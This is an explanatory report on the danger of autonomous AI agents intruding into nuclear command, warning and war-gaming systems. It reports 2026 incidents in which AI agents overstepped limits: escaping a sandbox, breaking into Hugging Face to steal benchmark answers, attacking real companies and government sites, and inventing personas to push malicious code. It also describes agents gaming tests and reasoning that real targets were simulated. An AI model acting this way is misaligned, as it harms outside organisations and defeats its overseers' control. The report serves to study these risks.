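# Autonomous AI attacks on nuclear and war-gaming systems: the dangers and the proposed safeguards

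## What systems are at stake, and what counts as an autonomous AI attack?

Nuclear-armed states depend on computers to warn them of an attack, transmit their leaders' orders and plan for war. People have worried about break-ins to these computers for about as long as the computers have existed, but the intruder could now be an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. An autonomous AI attack is an intrusion in which an agent chooses and carries out most of the steps itself, whether or not a person chose the target.

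Real armed forces mostly keep war games, warning displays and launch systems separate. The popular picture comes from the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which one computer does all three jobs. A teenager looking for computer games breaks into it and starts a simulated nuclear war that officers mistake for a real one.

### From a missile launch to a launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures by which leaders learn of an attack and send nuclear orders. The American version is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, cites some estimates that it includes 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces how a warning moves through the American system, drawing partly on interviews with Robert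 Kehler, a retired general who once commanded the US nuclear forces.

A warning begins when satellites with infrared sensors detect the plume of a large rocket, almost as soon as its engine lights. Ground stations process the data and send it to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Teams at NORAD and Strategic Command then judge how confident they are that an attack is under way. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out that software already does part of the detecting and tracking, but people still interpret the result.

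Ground radars provide a check on the satellites' warnings. The five American sites, from Greenland to California, have a range of about 3,000 miles and would detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch. The military wants two independent sources that work on different physical principles ("dual phenomenology"), so that whatever causes a false reading from the satellites will probably not cause one from the radars. But a president under enough pressure might decide before the radar data arrives.

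Meanwhile, the officers on duty confer over a secure link and bring in increasingly senior people. If they question the alarm and can't rule it out, the president joins. If it looked like a massive surprise attack, they would probably call the president at once. A missile from Russia needs about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast needs perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. One option is launch on warning, which means launching nuclear weapons after an attack is detected and before it lands. Another is to wait, and defenders of the present system argue that a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack.

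Only the president can order a launch. The president picks from prepared strike options, which a military aide carries in a briefcase, and proves his identity with a code from a card. The Pentagon command center turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and can send it within a minute. Launch crews take codes from a locked safe and compare them with the codes in the message. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and the missiles launch if two crews turn their keys. Land-based missiles can launch two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about 15, and nobody can recall them after launch.

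The crews can therefore check that an order is authentic, but not whether the warning behind it was true. Knight-Boyle rates the chance of a launch without a presidential order as extremely low. Warnings are less secure. Greg Weaver, a former strategy official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that confidence in a warning can be very high but is hardly ever absolute. Anyone studying the risk from intruders thus has more reason to look at the warnings at the start of the chain than at the launch orders at its end.

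### The nuclear enterprise and the air gap

The nuclear enterprise around this core consists of the laboratories, factories, suppliers and office networks that design, build and maintain the weapons. It holds designs, parts lists and test results but does not launch weapons. The United States has observed a moratorium on explosive nuclear tests since 1992 (Defence Industry Europe, *CRS report reviews U.S. nuclear weapons test moratorium*), and its laboratories now judge old warheads largely through computer models and smaller experiments. An intruder who altered those data could do harm without stealing anything.

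The systems at stake also include civil nuclear programmes and programmes that other states suspect of hiding a weapons effort. An enrichment plant concentrates the kind of uranium that splits most readily, and the same machines can produce the low concentrations used in reactor fuel and the high ones used in bombs. Reactors create plutonium, another bomb material, as they run. A break-in at such a facility can therefore start a dispute between states even where no weapon exists.

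People are usually confident in the security of all these systems because of the air gap, the separation of a network from the internet and from less trusted networks. The Pentagon's everyday network, NIPRNet, connects to the internet, but its networks for classified and top-secret material, SIPRNet and JWICS, are air-gapped, as IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* explains. Much of the older NC3 equipment never had an internet connection, so Knight-Boyle considers it largely invulnerable to cyberattack, but he expects its modern replacements to be more exposed. An air gap doesn't isolate a network completely, because people still have to carry data and software across it. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that intruders do sometimes get into air-gapped networks.

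### War games, simulations and exercises

A war game is a structured contest in which players, human or AI, make decisions in an invented conflict. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe one that the research organisation RAND ran four times. The players sat as a mock committee of the US National Security Council, faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and had to recommend a response to the president. (RAND calls it an exercise, which shows how loosely people use these words.)

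A defence simulation is software that models forces, weapons or battles for planning, training or testing. It may need no players. *Perilous Surrender* (Kampmark, 2026) mentions an example in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set AI agents against experienced pilots in simulated air combat. An exercise is a rehearsal by real units or staffs, often with real equipment and invented events. One example is Global Thunder, an annual Strategic Command exercise in nuclear command and control.

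None of these war-gaming systems can fire a missile, but this report covers them alongside nuclear systems partly because of the information they contain. Planners match weapons to targets by explosive yield, range, accuracy and how well the target could withstand a strike, and they update the plans constantly. A simulation needs realistic figures to be useful for this work, so anyone who reads those figures learns something about the real plan.

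War games also shape what commanders expect. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he used to gather his staff at Strategic Command for tabletop sessions on scenarios the planning guidance did not cover, to get them used to surprise. If sessions like that work, commanders could learn the wrong lesson from a corrupted game just as well. Simulations also sometimes run on or near live equipment. In November 1979, data from a training scenario appeared on NORAD's working displays as a Soviet missile attack.

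### Who chose the target

Writers on AI attacks often use "rogue" for very different things. It helps to ask who picked the target.

In some cases a state or a criminal intends the attack and uses the agent as a tool. The US Army is seeking such an agent under the codename ECHOTRIBBLE, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), which draws on documents that The Intercept uncovered. The Army wants an agent that can work in air-gapped environments with minimal human oversight, report back as little as possible and then erase itself. Operators would set the triggers for what and where to attack. Whether a working version exists is unknown. Criminals, however, are known to have used an agent of their own. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that the security company Symantec caught one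 whose makers had authorised it to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It stole credentials and computing power, and Symantec thought its makers meant each break-in to provide the resources for the next.

In other cases a person sets a task and the agent oversteps it. The standard example is the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Some researchers object to calling this rogue behaviour. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News (*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*) that the agents did what their training had rewarded, inside a badly secured test. He may well be right about the cause, but the attack still counts as autonomous because no human selected Hugging Face as a target or approved the attack.

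The remaining possibility is a self-sustaining agent, one that could pay for and keep up its own operation without its developer. Some authors say "sovereign" or "self-sovereign". Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, require four properties: the agent works without real-time oversight, acquires and spends its own resources, can move or copy itself between computers, and adapts when conditions change. They turn two of these into thresholds. An agent funds itself when

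$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}},$$

that is, when its expected revenue $R$ over some period at least covers its operating cost $C_{\text{op}}$, which includes computing, tools, fees and the waste from failed attempts. Money alone does not make it durable, because whoever runs the host machine can still switch it off. It becomes durable when

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}},$$

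meaning that new copies start up faster than people remove old ones.

The July agents crossed neither line. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* observes that they earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power. The models also kept running on OpenAI's own hardware, which Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* notes someone could have unplugged as a last resort.

Small experiments already have some of the parts of a fully autonomous AI agent. Agents on Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024, hold their own digital wallets, raise money for their running costs and create successors, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026). However, Qu and colleagues pointed to agents' unreliable performance over long jobs, and to a benchmark in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. That figure dates from 2025 and agents have improved a great deal since, so it is weak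 evidence that fully autonomous agents are far off.

An agent can end up in this position without having strange desires. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control ar putea să nu fie cel mai mare pericol* cites more ordinary ways this could happen, listed by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Somebody might instruct the agent to survive or give it a task so long that it never finishes, or the agent might work out that staying in operation is the best way to do its job.

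The boundaries between these kinds of attack are not firm. Suppose a state released an agent built to act alone and report little, and the agent attacked outside the conditions the state had set. The state would be responsible for an attack that nobody in its government had ordered, and it might not know about it. The victim could struggle to tell from the damage which kind of attack it had suffered.

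### What the attack does

Attacks also differ in their effect on the system, and here the chain from satellite to launch crew is a useful guide.

An intruder may steal data, such as war plans, warhead designs or the layout of a network. Theft leaves the system working, so the owner may not notice it for a long time. The owner is more likely to notice if an intruder blocks a system, for example by cutting off a warning center's satellite feed or a command post's contact with its submarines. The people affected then have to guess whether the cause is a fault or the start of a war.

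Corrupting data may be worse than either, because the systems keep running but show false information. An attacker could alter the picture of incoming missiles, the record of where a component came from, or the results of a war game. The requirement for two kinds of sensor gives missile warning some protection, but nothing as strict seems to apply to most of the data in the wider nuclear enterprise.

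Taking control, the effect that *WarGames* made famous, means making the system act, for example by moving a satellite, stopping a centrifuge or sending an order. An actual launch would be very hard to cause this way, because the intruder would need valid codes and, in the American system, officers willing to turn keys. An intruder who corrupted the warning would not have to overcome these obstacles, because the president and the crews would be following their procedures correctly.

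A separate debate is about whether a state should hand launch decisions to its own AI. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi issued a simpler statement along the same lines. Pranay Vaddi, a White House arms control official at the time, describes it in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* as a shared intent more than an agreement. His former colleague Chris McGuire adds that the promise was never meant to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where he expects it to improve early warning. Such pledges cover AI that a state chooses to install, not an agent that enters its systems without permission, and a human in the loop can still be looking at false data. Automated retaliation, such as the Soviet Perimeter system,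 the best-known example, raises separate dangers.

### What has happened so far

As of 5 December 2026, no public report describes an AI agent autonomously breaking into a nuclear command system or a military war game. Two recent cases are similar enough to be mistaken for such an attack.

On 4 December the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of using an AI tool called ARTEX against several US agencies. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* covers the story and China's denial. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that the CIA system involved was unclassified and that investigators have not established whether the hackers obtained anything especially sensitive. The FBI warned in November that intruders using ARTEX sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours, but it has not publicly tied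 the tool to these breaches. If the suspicion is correct, people chose the targets and used the AI to attack them.

The other case was not an attack, at least on the public evidence. WIRED reported in October that a contractor had connected a personal AI coding agent to a Pentagon system on NIPRNet. The agent ran there for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. Accenture, the contractor's employer, says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. IBTimes UK found no evidence that anyone had reached the classified networks.

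The public record is a poor guide to whether autonomous AI attacks have occurred. Companies disclosed most of what is known about agents that overstepped their tasks, and a government that found such an agent inside a nuclear network would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

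## Can AI agents break into defended networks, and do they do it unprompted?

The public evidence about AI agents as intruders comes mostly from tests on simulated networks, which mainly show what an agent can do when someone orders an attack, and from AI companies' disclosures about their own models, which show what agents have done without such an order. Both kinds of evidence matter because a capable agent that never overstepped its task would be dangerous only if someone used it with harmful intent.

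### The hardest simulated network so far

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that an agent tries to take over. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A newer version of the model later became the first to solve Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

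AISI meant its Zero Energy range to be much harder. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two OpenAI models had solved it by the start of December.

Zero Energy, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. The network has separate zones for corporate, management and research systems, with several layers of protection, and AISI did not deliberately include a route through them. An agent started without login credentials and was told only to gain administrative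 control of the research zone.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished (an unrelated technical fault cut a twelfth short), and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a hundred attempts would come to about $17,000, which would hardly deter a state or even a modest criminal group.

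A configuration error made the test easier than AISI intended. The agents could reach internal systems directly, without first compromising the company's outer machines. AISI describes this as starting from a position of "assumed compromise". The result is therefore much weaker evidence about whether an agent can get into a hardened network than about what it can do once inside.

The individual machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI system watched for alarms or responded to them. This seems the most important limitation, since 15 hours is a long time for an intruder to go unchallenged on a network with a competent security team. AISI had also turned off one of the standard Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were also off, though that matters less for a state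 with its own model.

The test could also make the models look weaker than they are, because AISI did not try to find their upper limit. It thinks that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive abilities, gives a broader sample from September. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra failed the other 140, so a perfect score on one range does not mean that the model can break into any system.

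Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the Zero Energy result a significant step up, but said it did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also expects models with similar abilities and freely downloadable weights to be released during 2027. Anyone with enough computing power could run those without a company's safeguards.

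Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is fairly direct evidence on the ability to attack from a general goal, though a simulated company is not a real critical system.

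### The Mythos test on classified American systems

At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a more cautious account, saying that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the company's Mythos model on highly secure government systems and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

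Finding a flaw in a program is a step towards a break-in, and sometimes a small one. The intruder may be unable to reach the flaw, or another layer of security may block its use.

It is hard to tell which account is more accurate. Warner was repeating what a general had told him and may have simplified it. The official had an obvious reason to play the matter down, and the denial didn't address whether Mythos exploited any of the flaws later or whether anyone asked it to try. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. It is reasonable to believe from this evidence that Mythos quickly found real weaknesses in some very secure systems, but not that it took over most of them.

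Neither Warner nor the official explained how the model reached systems that the government normally keeps off the internet. The intelligence agencies took part in the test, so they presumably gave the model access. If so, the test showed that these systems had flaws despite their isolation but, like Zero Energy, did not show an agent getting past that isolation.

Mythos may not be special in this respect. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders objected to US restrictions on Anthropic's models, writing that the models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

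### Agents in real attacks

As of September 2026, Google's threat analysts had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). But attackers had come close. In one case from the spring, an AI system given instructions by an attacker stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours and handled problems along the way by itself.

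On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported attackers automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time" (quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). The evidence came from a server that the attackers had left exposed. It held data stolen from victims and a tool named exploit_agent, which was connected to several AI models. The operator wrote notes in Russian and seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

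This is an autonomous AI attack in the sense used here, but a fairly modest one. The tool targeted flaws that already had fixes, so it threatened organisations that were slow to update. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not name the operator, count the victims or establish that the agent's own attacks had produced the stolen data. A label on the server described the project as a pilot.

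Google's analysts also think that current attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed, leaving traces that make them easier to catch. They expect the tools to improve on this. Chief analyst John Hultquist said that attackers were mostly using known weaknesses faster and at larger scale, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. A defence network with good monitoring and prompt updates should withstand such tools better than a French media site. But the FBI's November alert about ARTEX, the AI tool suspected in the breaches of US agencies, lists defence and energy among the sectors that attackers have already tried it on.

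### What agents have done without instructions

In all these cases a person wanted a break-in, but in the events that alarmed people most in 2026, the agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack.

The July attack on Hugging Face began during an OpenAI test of how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, could solve ExploitGym, a public set of hacking problems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and placed them in an environment without internet access. The agents got out and correctly worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test materials, had the solutions. They then cheated on the test by breaking into the company's systems and taking the solutions from a database, as Kahn and Forlini describe in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026).

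The attack was also larger than it first appeared. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, found that about 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages in a week on a shared message board, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Tuquero (2026) reports in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that agents began picking up tasks from one another.

AISI had its own incident later that month, described in its *Incident Report*. While comparing two cyber ranges, it ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. In 10 of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

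In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Unlike OpenAI's agents, AISI's had not escaped. AISI had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the usual filters against misuse.

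Anthropic found four incidents in its own records in which Claude attacked real systems during exercises. Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target and was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access on. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 got malicious software onto 15 real systems and then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside systems and stopped when it realised that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after being unable to abort its task.

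Reports from September 2026 suggest that agents sometimes misbehave during ordinary work too, not just in hacking exercises. OpenAI's agents probed several US government websites over the summer while doing mostly routine research, according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*. They obtained Census Bureau data that was already public, passed on public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission through another website, and tried and failed to get into the Education Department's site for civil rights data. OpenAI said its models often turn to government sites because the sites are authoritative.

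Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the national healthcare database, but researchers at the AI lab Transluce, who found the activity, described an unsuccessful attempt on the website of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Other independent researchers traced OpenAI agents to at least 12 more websites, including one where the FBI publishes crime statistics. They stressed that the agents had not entered a private FBI database, as Nolan reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026).

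Anthropic published a further review in October 2026, covering evaluations and its staff's own use of Claude. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes mostly cases in which Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around the obstacle. One model ran commands on a university's server to complete some calculations. Another submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which the police system marked as spam.

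Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The White House called the same events "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Both descriptions may be fair, because the agents did little damage but acted on government systems, and nobody knew for some time.

| Incident | When it happened | Who discovered it | Delay | Source |
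|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Days | Tuquero |
| AISI's runs | 25–28 July | AISI's security team | Up to three days | AISI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | About seven months | Anthropic |
| Other three Claude incidents | From April | Anthropic, in late July | Up to about three months | Anthropic |
| Australian health site | June | OpenAI learned of it in August | About two months | CNN |
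| US department sites | Summer | Transluce, reported in September | Unclear | CNN |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | Ten weeks | Search Engine Journal |

Discovery was quick when someone was monitoring network traffic at the time, but slow when a company had to search old records. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations in Anthropic's first three incidents had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them. The table includes only incidents that someone eventually found, so the typical delay could be longer than it shows.

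### Why a forbidden system can look like a means

An agent can behave like this if it has a task, is skilled enough to see several ways of completing it, and gives too little weight to the reasons against some of them. It does not need to want power or have any goal of its own. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Tuquero that developers train some agents to be highly persistent and sometimes give them impossible tasks, and that some agents have then looked for ways to cheat.

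A crude model makes the argument easier to examine. Suppose completing the task is worth 1 to the agent. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be its chance of success if it stays within bounds, and $p_{\text{out}}$ its chance if it also uses a forbidden system. Let $c$ be the weight that training has given to leaving such systems alone, and $q$ the agent's estimate of the probability that the system is real and off limits. The agent will go out of bounds when

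$$p_{\text{out}} - q\,c > p_{\text{in}}.$$

Real agents probably don't calculate anything so tidy, but each term corresponds to something that investigators found.

When a task is impossible as set, $p_{\text{in}}$ is zero, and even a small chance of success elsewhere becomes attractive. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Many of the cases in Anthropic's October review also began with unclear or impossible tasks. Flawed tasks can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed.

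Better hacking skills raise $p_{\text{out}}$. A weak agent may leave other people's systems alone because it can't get into them, and its developers may mistake this for restraint. AISI admits to a similar error. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. What agents do unprompted therefore depends partly on what they can do. If $c$ stays the same while skill grows, unprompted attacks should become more common.

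OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But AISI reported on 28 September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The findings may differ because OpenAI and AISI use different tests. Or training may have made the model more restrained, while its ability to gain from breaking the rules increased more.

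The weight $c$ also depends on whether anyone has told the agent what the bounds are. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were part of the exercise. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it thought this unnecessary for models trained to behave well. The instructions for the Philadelphia task ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms. The agents evidently did not assume these limits, many of which people would take for granted.

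### Did the agents think it was a test?

If an agent believes that everything around it is simulated, $q$ is close to zero and an attack seems to have no downside. Anthropic first explained its incidents roughly this way, saying in July that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it took them for part of the exercise. Claude had been in an exercise, and its written reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation.

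Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation in September, after a closer study. It now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let it continue. The company reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. Only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Anthropic also showed the individual pieces of evidence, without the preceding context, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise a real system.

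Under the inequality, if $c$ had been large, raising $q$ should have stopped the attack well before certainty. The attack stopped only near certainty, which suggests that Mythos 5 gave real-world harm some weight, but not much. This also casts doubt on the model's stated beliefs, since an agent that would act the same way whether or not a system was real has little reason to find out.

The other models behaved differently. The internal research model spent a lot of effort checking whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was working inside a complete copy of it. It stopped when it discovered the mistake, but in most reruns it kept attacking. Opus 4.7 understood that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

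The July break-in at Hugging Face does not fit well with the idea that the agents mistook real systems for simulations. They went to Hugging Face because they had inferred that the real company held the answers, and a simulated copy would have been less useful to them. AISI describes the evidence from its own runs as mixed and cannot tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

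Anthropic's later models are less willing to take harmful actions, but they still do poorly. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. When Anthropic recreated the original Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, it is hard to know how they would behave if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one.

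This kind of confusion is especially troublesome for armed forces. Their exercises and war games deliberately imitate real systems, so an agent that has learned to treat doubtful cases as simulated will encounter many such cases.

### Faulty software or loss of human control?

Experts disagree about what to call this behavior. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared it to losing to a chess program, which is only pursuing its objective. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University said agents follow their users' instructions, which can conflict with other things people expect, such as not hacking into systems. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who co-chairs the AI caucus in the US House of Representatives, called the probing of government websites "another example of a loss of human control". Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the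 University of Louisville, went further and told Kahn and Forlini that AI models are ultimately uncontrollable.

There is a strong case that bad engineering caused these incidents. Anthropic's exercises were misconfigured, and the company believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. AISI wrote some faulty instructions and wasn't monitoring the runs in real time. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the exercises. People can fix these faults, and the improvement in Anthropic's newer models suggests training helps. California's attorney general evidently sees the Hugging Face attack as a company's failure too. He sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had inadequate safeguards and misled the public about safety, which OpenAI denies.

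Calling an incident a software fault does not show that people were in control. OpenAI isolated its agents from the internet, but they got out anyway. Some of AISI's agents broke the rules when their instructions were sound. Nobody can stop an agent whose actions they don't know about, and agents' actions went unnoticed for days at Hugging Face and for months in several other cases.

The disagreement is partly about what "loss of control" should mean. Agents repeatedly attacked outsiders in 2026, and the people responsible found out too late to prevent it, which is loss of control in a weak sense. It wasn't loss of control in the stronger sense that nobody could have switched the agents off, since AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. The weaker sense is the relevant one for the owner of a nuclear network, because an intrusion lasting a few days could do serious harm even if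 the developer can end it with one command.

Russell's chess comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because a chess program can act only on the board, and nobody had managed to define similar limits for these agents. He doesn't seem to intend it as comfort, since he told Tuquero that agents are getting better at pursuing their objectives and that this causes increasing harm.

### What follows for an isolated military network

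None of these results shows an AI agent crossing an air gap. Zero Energy's agents started with access to the network, and the intelligence agencies presumably gave Mythos access to the classified systems. OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but they did it by exploiting software flaws, so a route to the internet existed. If a network had no such route, someone or something would have to carry the attack in.

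An agent also needs access to its model, and the most capable models run on powerful computers in data centres that an agent inside an isolated network couldn't reach. An attacker would have to bring a model small enough for the hardware inside, or find one already there. The US Army is looking for an agent that can work in air-gapped environments, which suggests that it considers this feasible. Downloadable models as capable as GPT-6 Astra would make it easier, though they would still need suitable hardware.

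The results are more worrying for what happens after an agent gets in. AISI lists as a limitation of Zero Energy that the whole network sits on the company's own premises, without the cloud services that most businesses now use. That hardly matters for an isolated military network, which can't rely on the public internet either. Zero Energy also has none of the old equipment that accumulates in real organisations, and nuclear forces have plenty of it. Some of these old machines are too simple or too unusual for an agent to do much with, while others may have flaws that nobody has fixed because updates are hard to bring into an isolated network.

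A military network would probably have people watching it, and the tests are least informative about that situation. An operator who noticed an agent within an hour would be in a far better position than AISI's fictional company. But the operator might not notice, since the organisations that Claude broke into did not detect the intrusions.

Whether an agent would target such a network unprompted depends on its task. The agents in these incidents targeted systems that held something useful to them, such as test answers or official statistics. Most tasks give an agent no reason to look for a missile-warning system, but a task about defence might. An agent told to win a war game would have much the same reason to look for the umpire's files as OpenAI's agents had to look for the answers to ExploitGym.

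The air gap would matter least if the armed forces had put the agent on the network themselves. Such an agent would already have its model, its hardware and some legitimate access, much like the agents in Zero Energy. To attack, it would only need to meet an obstacle in its assigned work and find a way around it through a system it was supposed to leave alone.

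## How exposed are nuclear weapons systems and nuclear programmes?

The closer a computer is to a nuclear weapon, the harder it usually is for an outsider to reach. Nuclear agencies' office networks connect to the internet, and intruders have broken into them several times. Launch orders travel mostly over equipment that isn't connected to the internet, and no public report describes a break-in to that equipment. There is also less evidence about the systems closest to the weapons. Nearly all the evidence is American, because the United States publishes audits of its nuclear agencies and most other nuclear-armed states don't.

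### Office networks and contractors

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, designs, builds and maintains American nuclear warheads. In July 2025 hackers broke into some of its systems through a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) cites a person with knowledge of the matter who knew of no sensitive or classified information that had been compromised. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) counts the agency among hundreds of victims and reports that Microsoft had seen three Chinese groups using the flaw as early as 7 July. In a statement carried by Israel National News, the Energy Department said it was "minimally impacted" and credited its wide use of Microsoft's cloud service and its own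 security systems.

The breach also reached the Kansas City National Security Campus, a plant that makes roughly 80% of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws* dates this to August and mentions Chinese state hackers and Russian criminals as possible culprits. ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* dates it to 18 July, a day before Microsoft released its fixes. If the July date is right, prompt updating could not have kept the hackers out. They reportedly reached only office systems, but Eberly's *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility* describes criticism of how close those were to the systems that run the factory.

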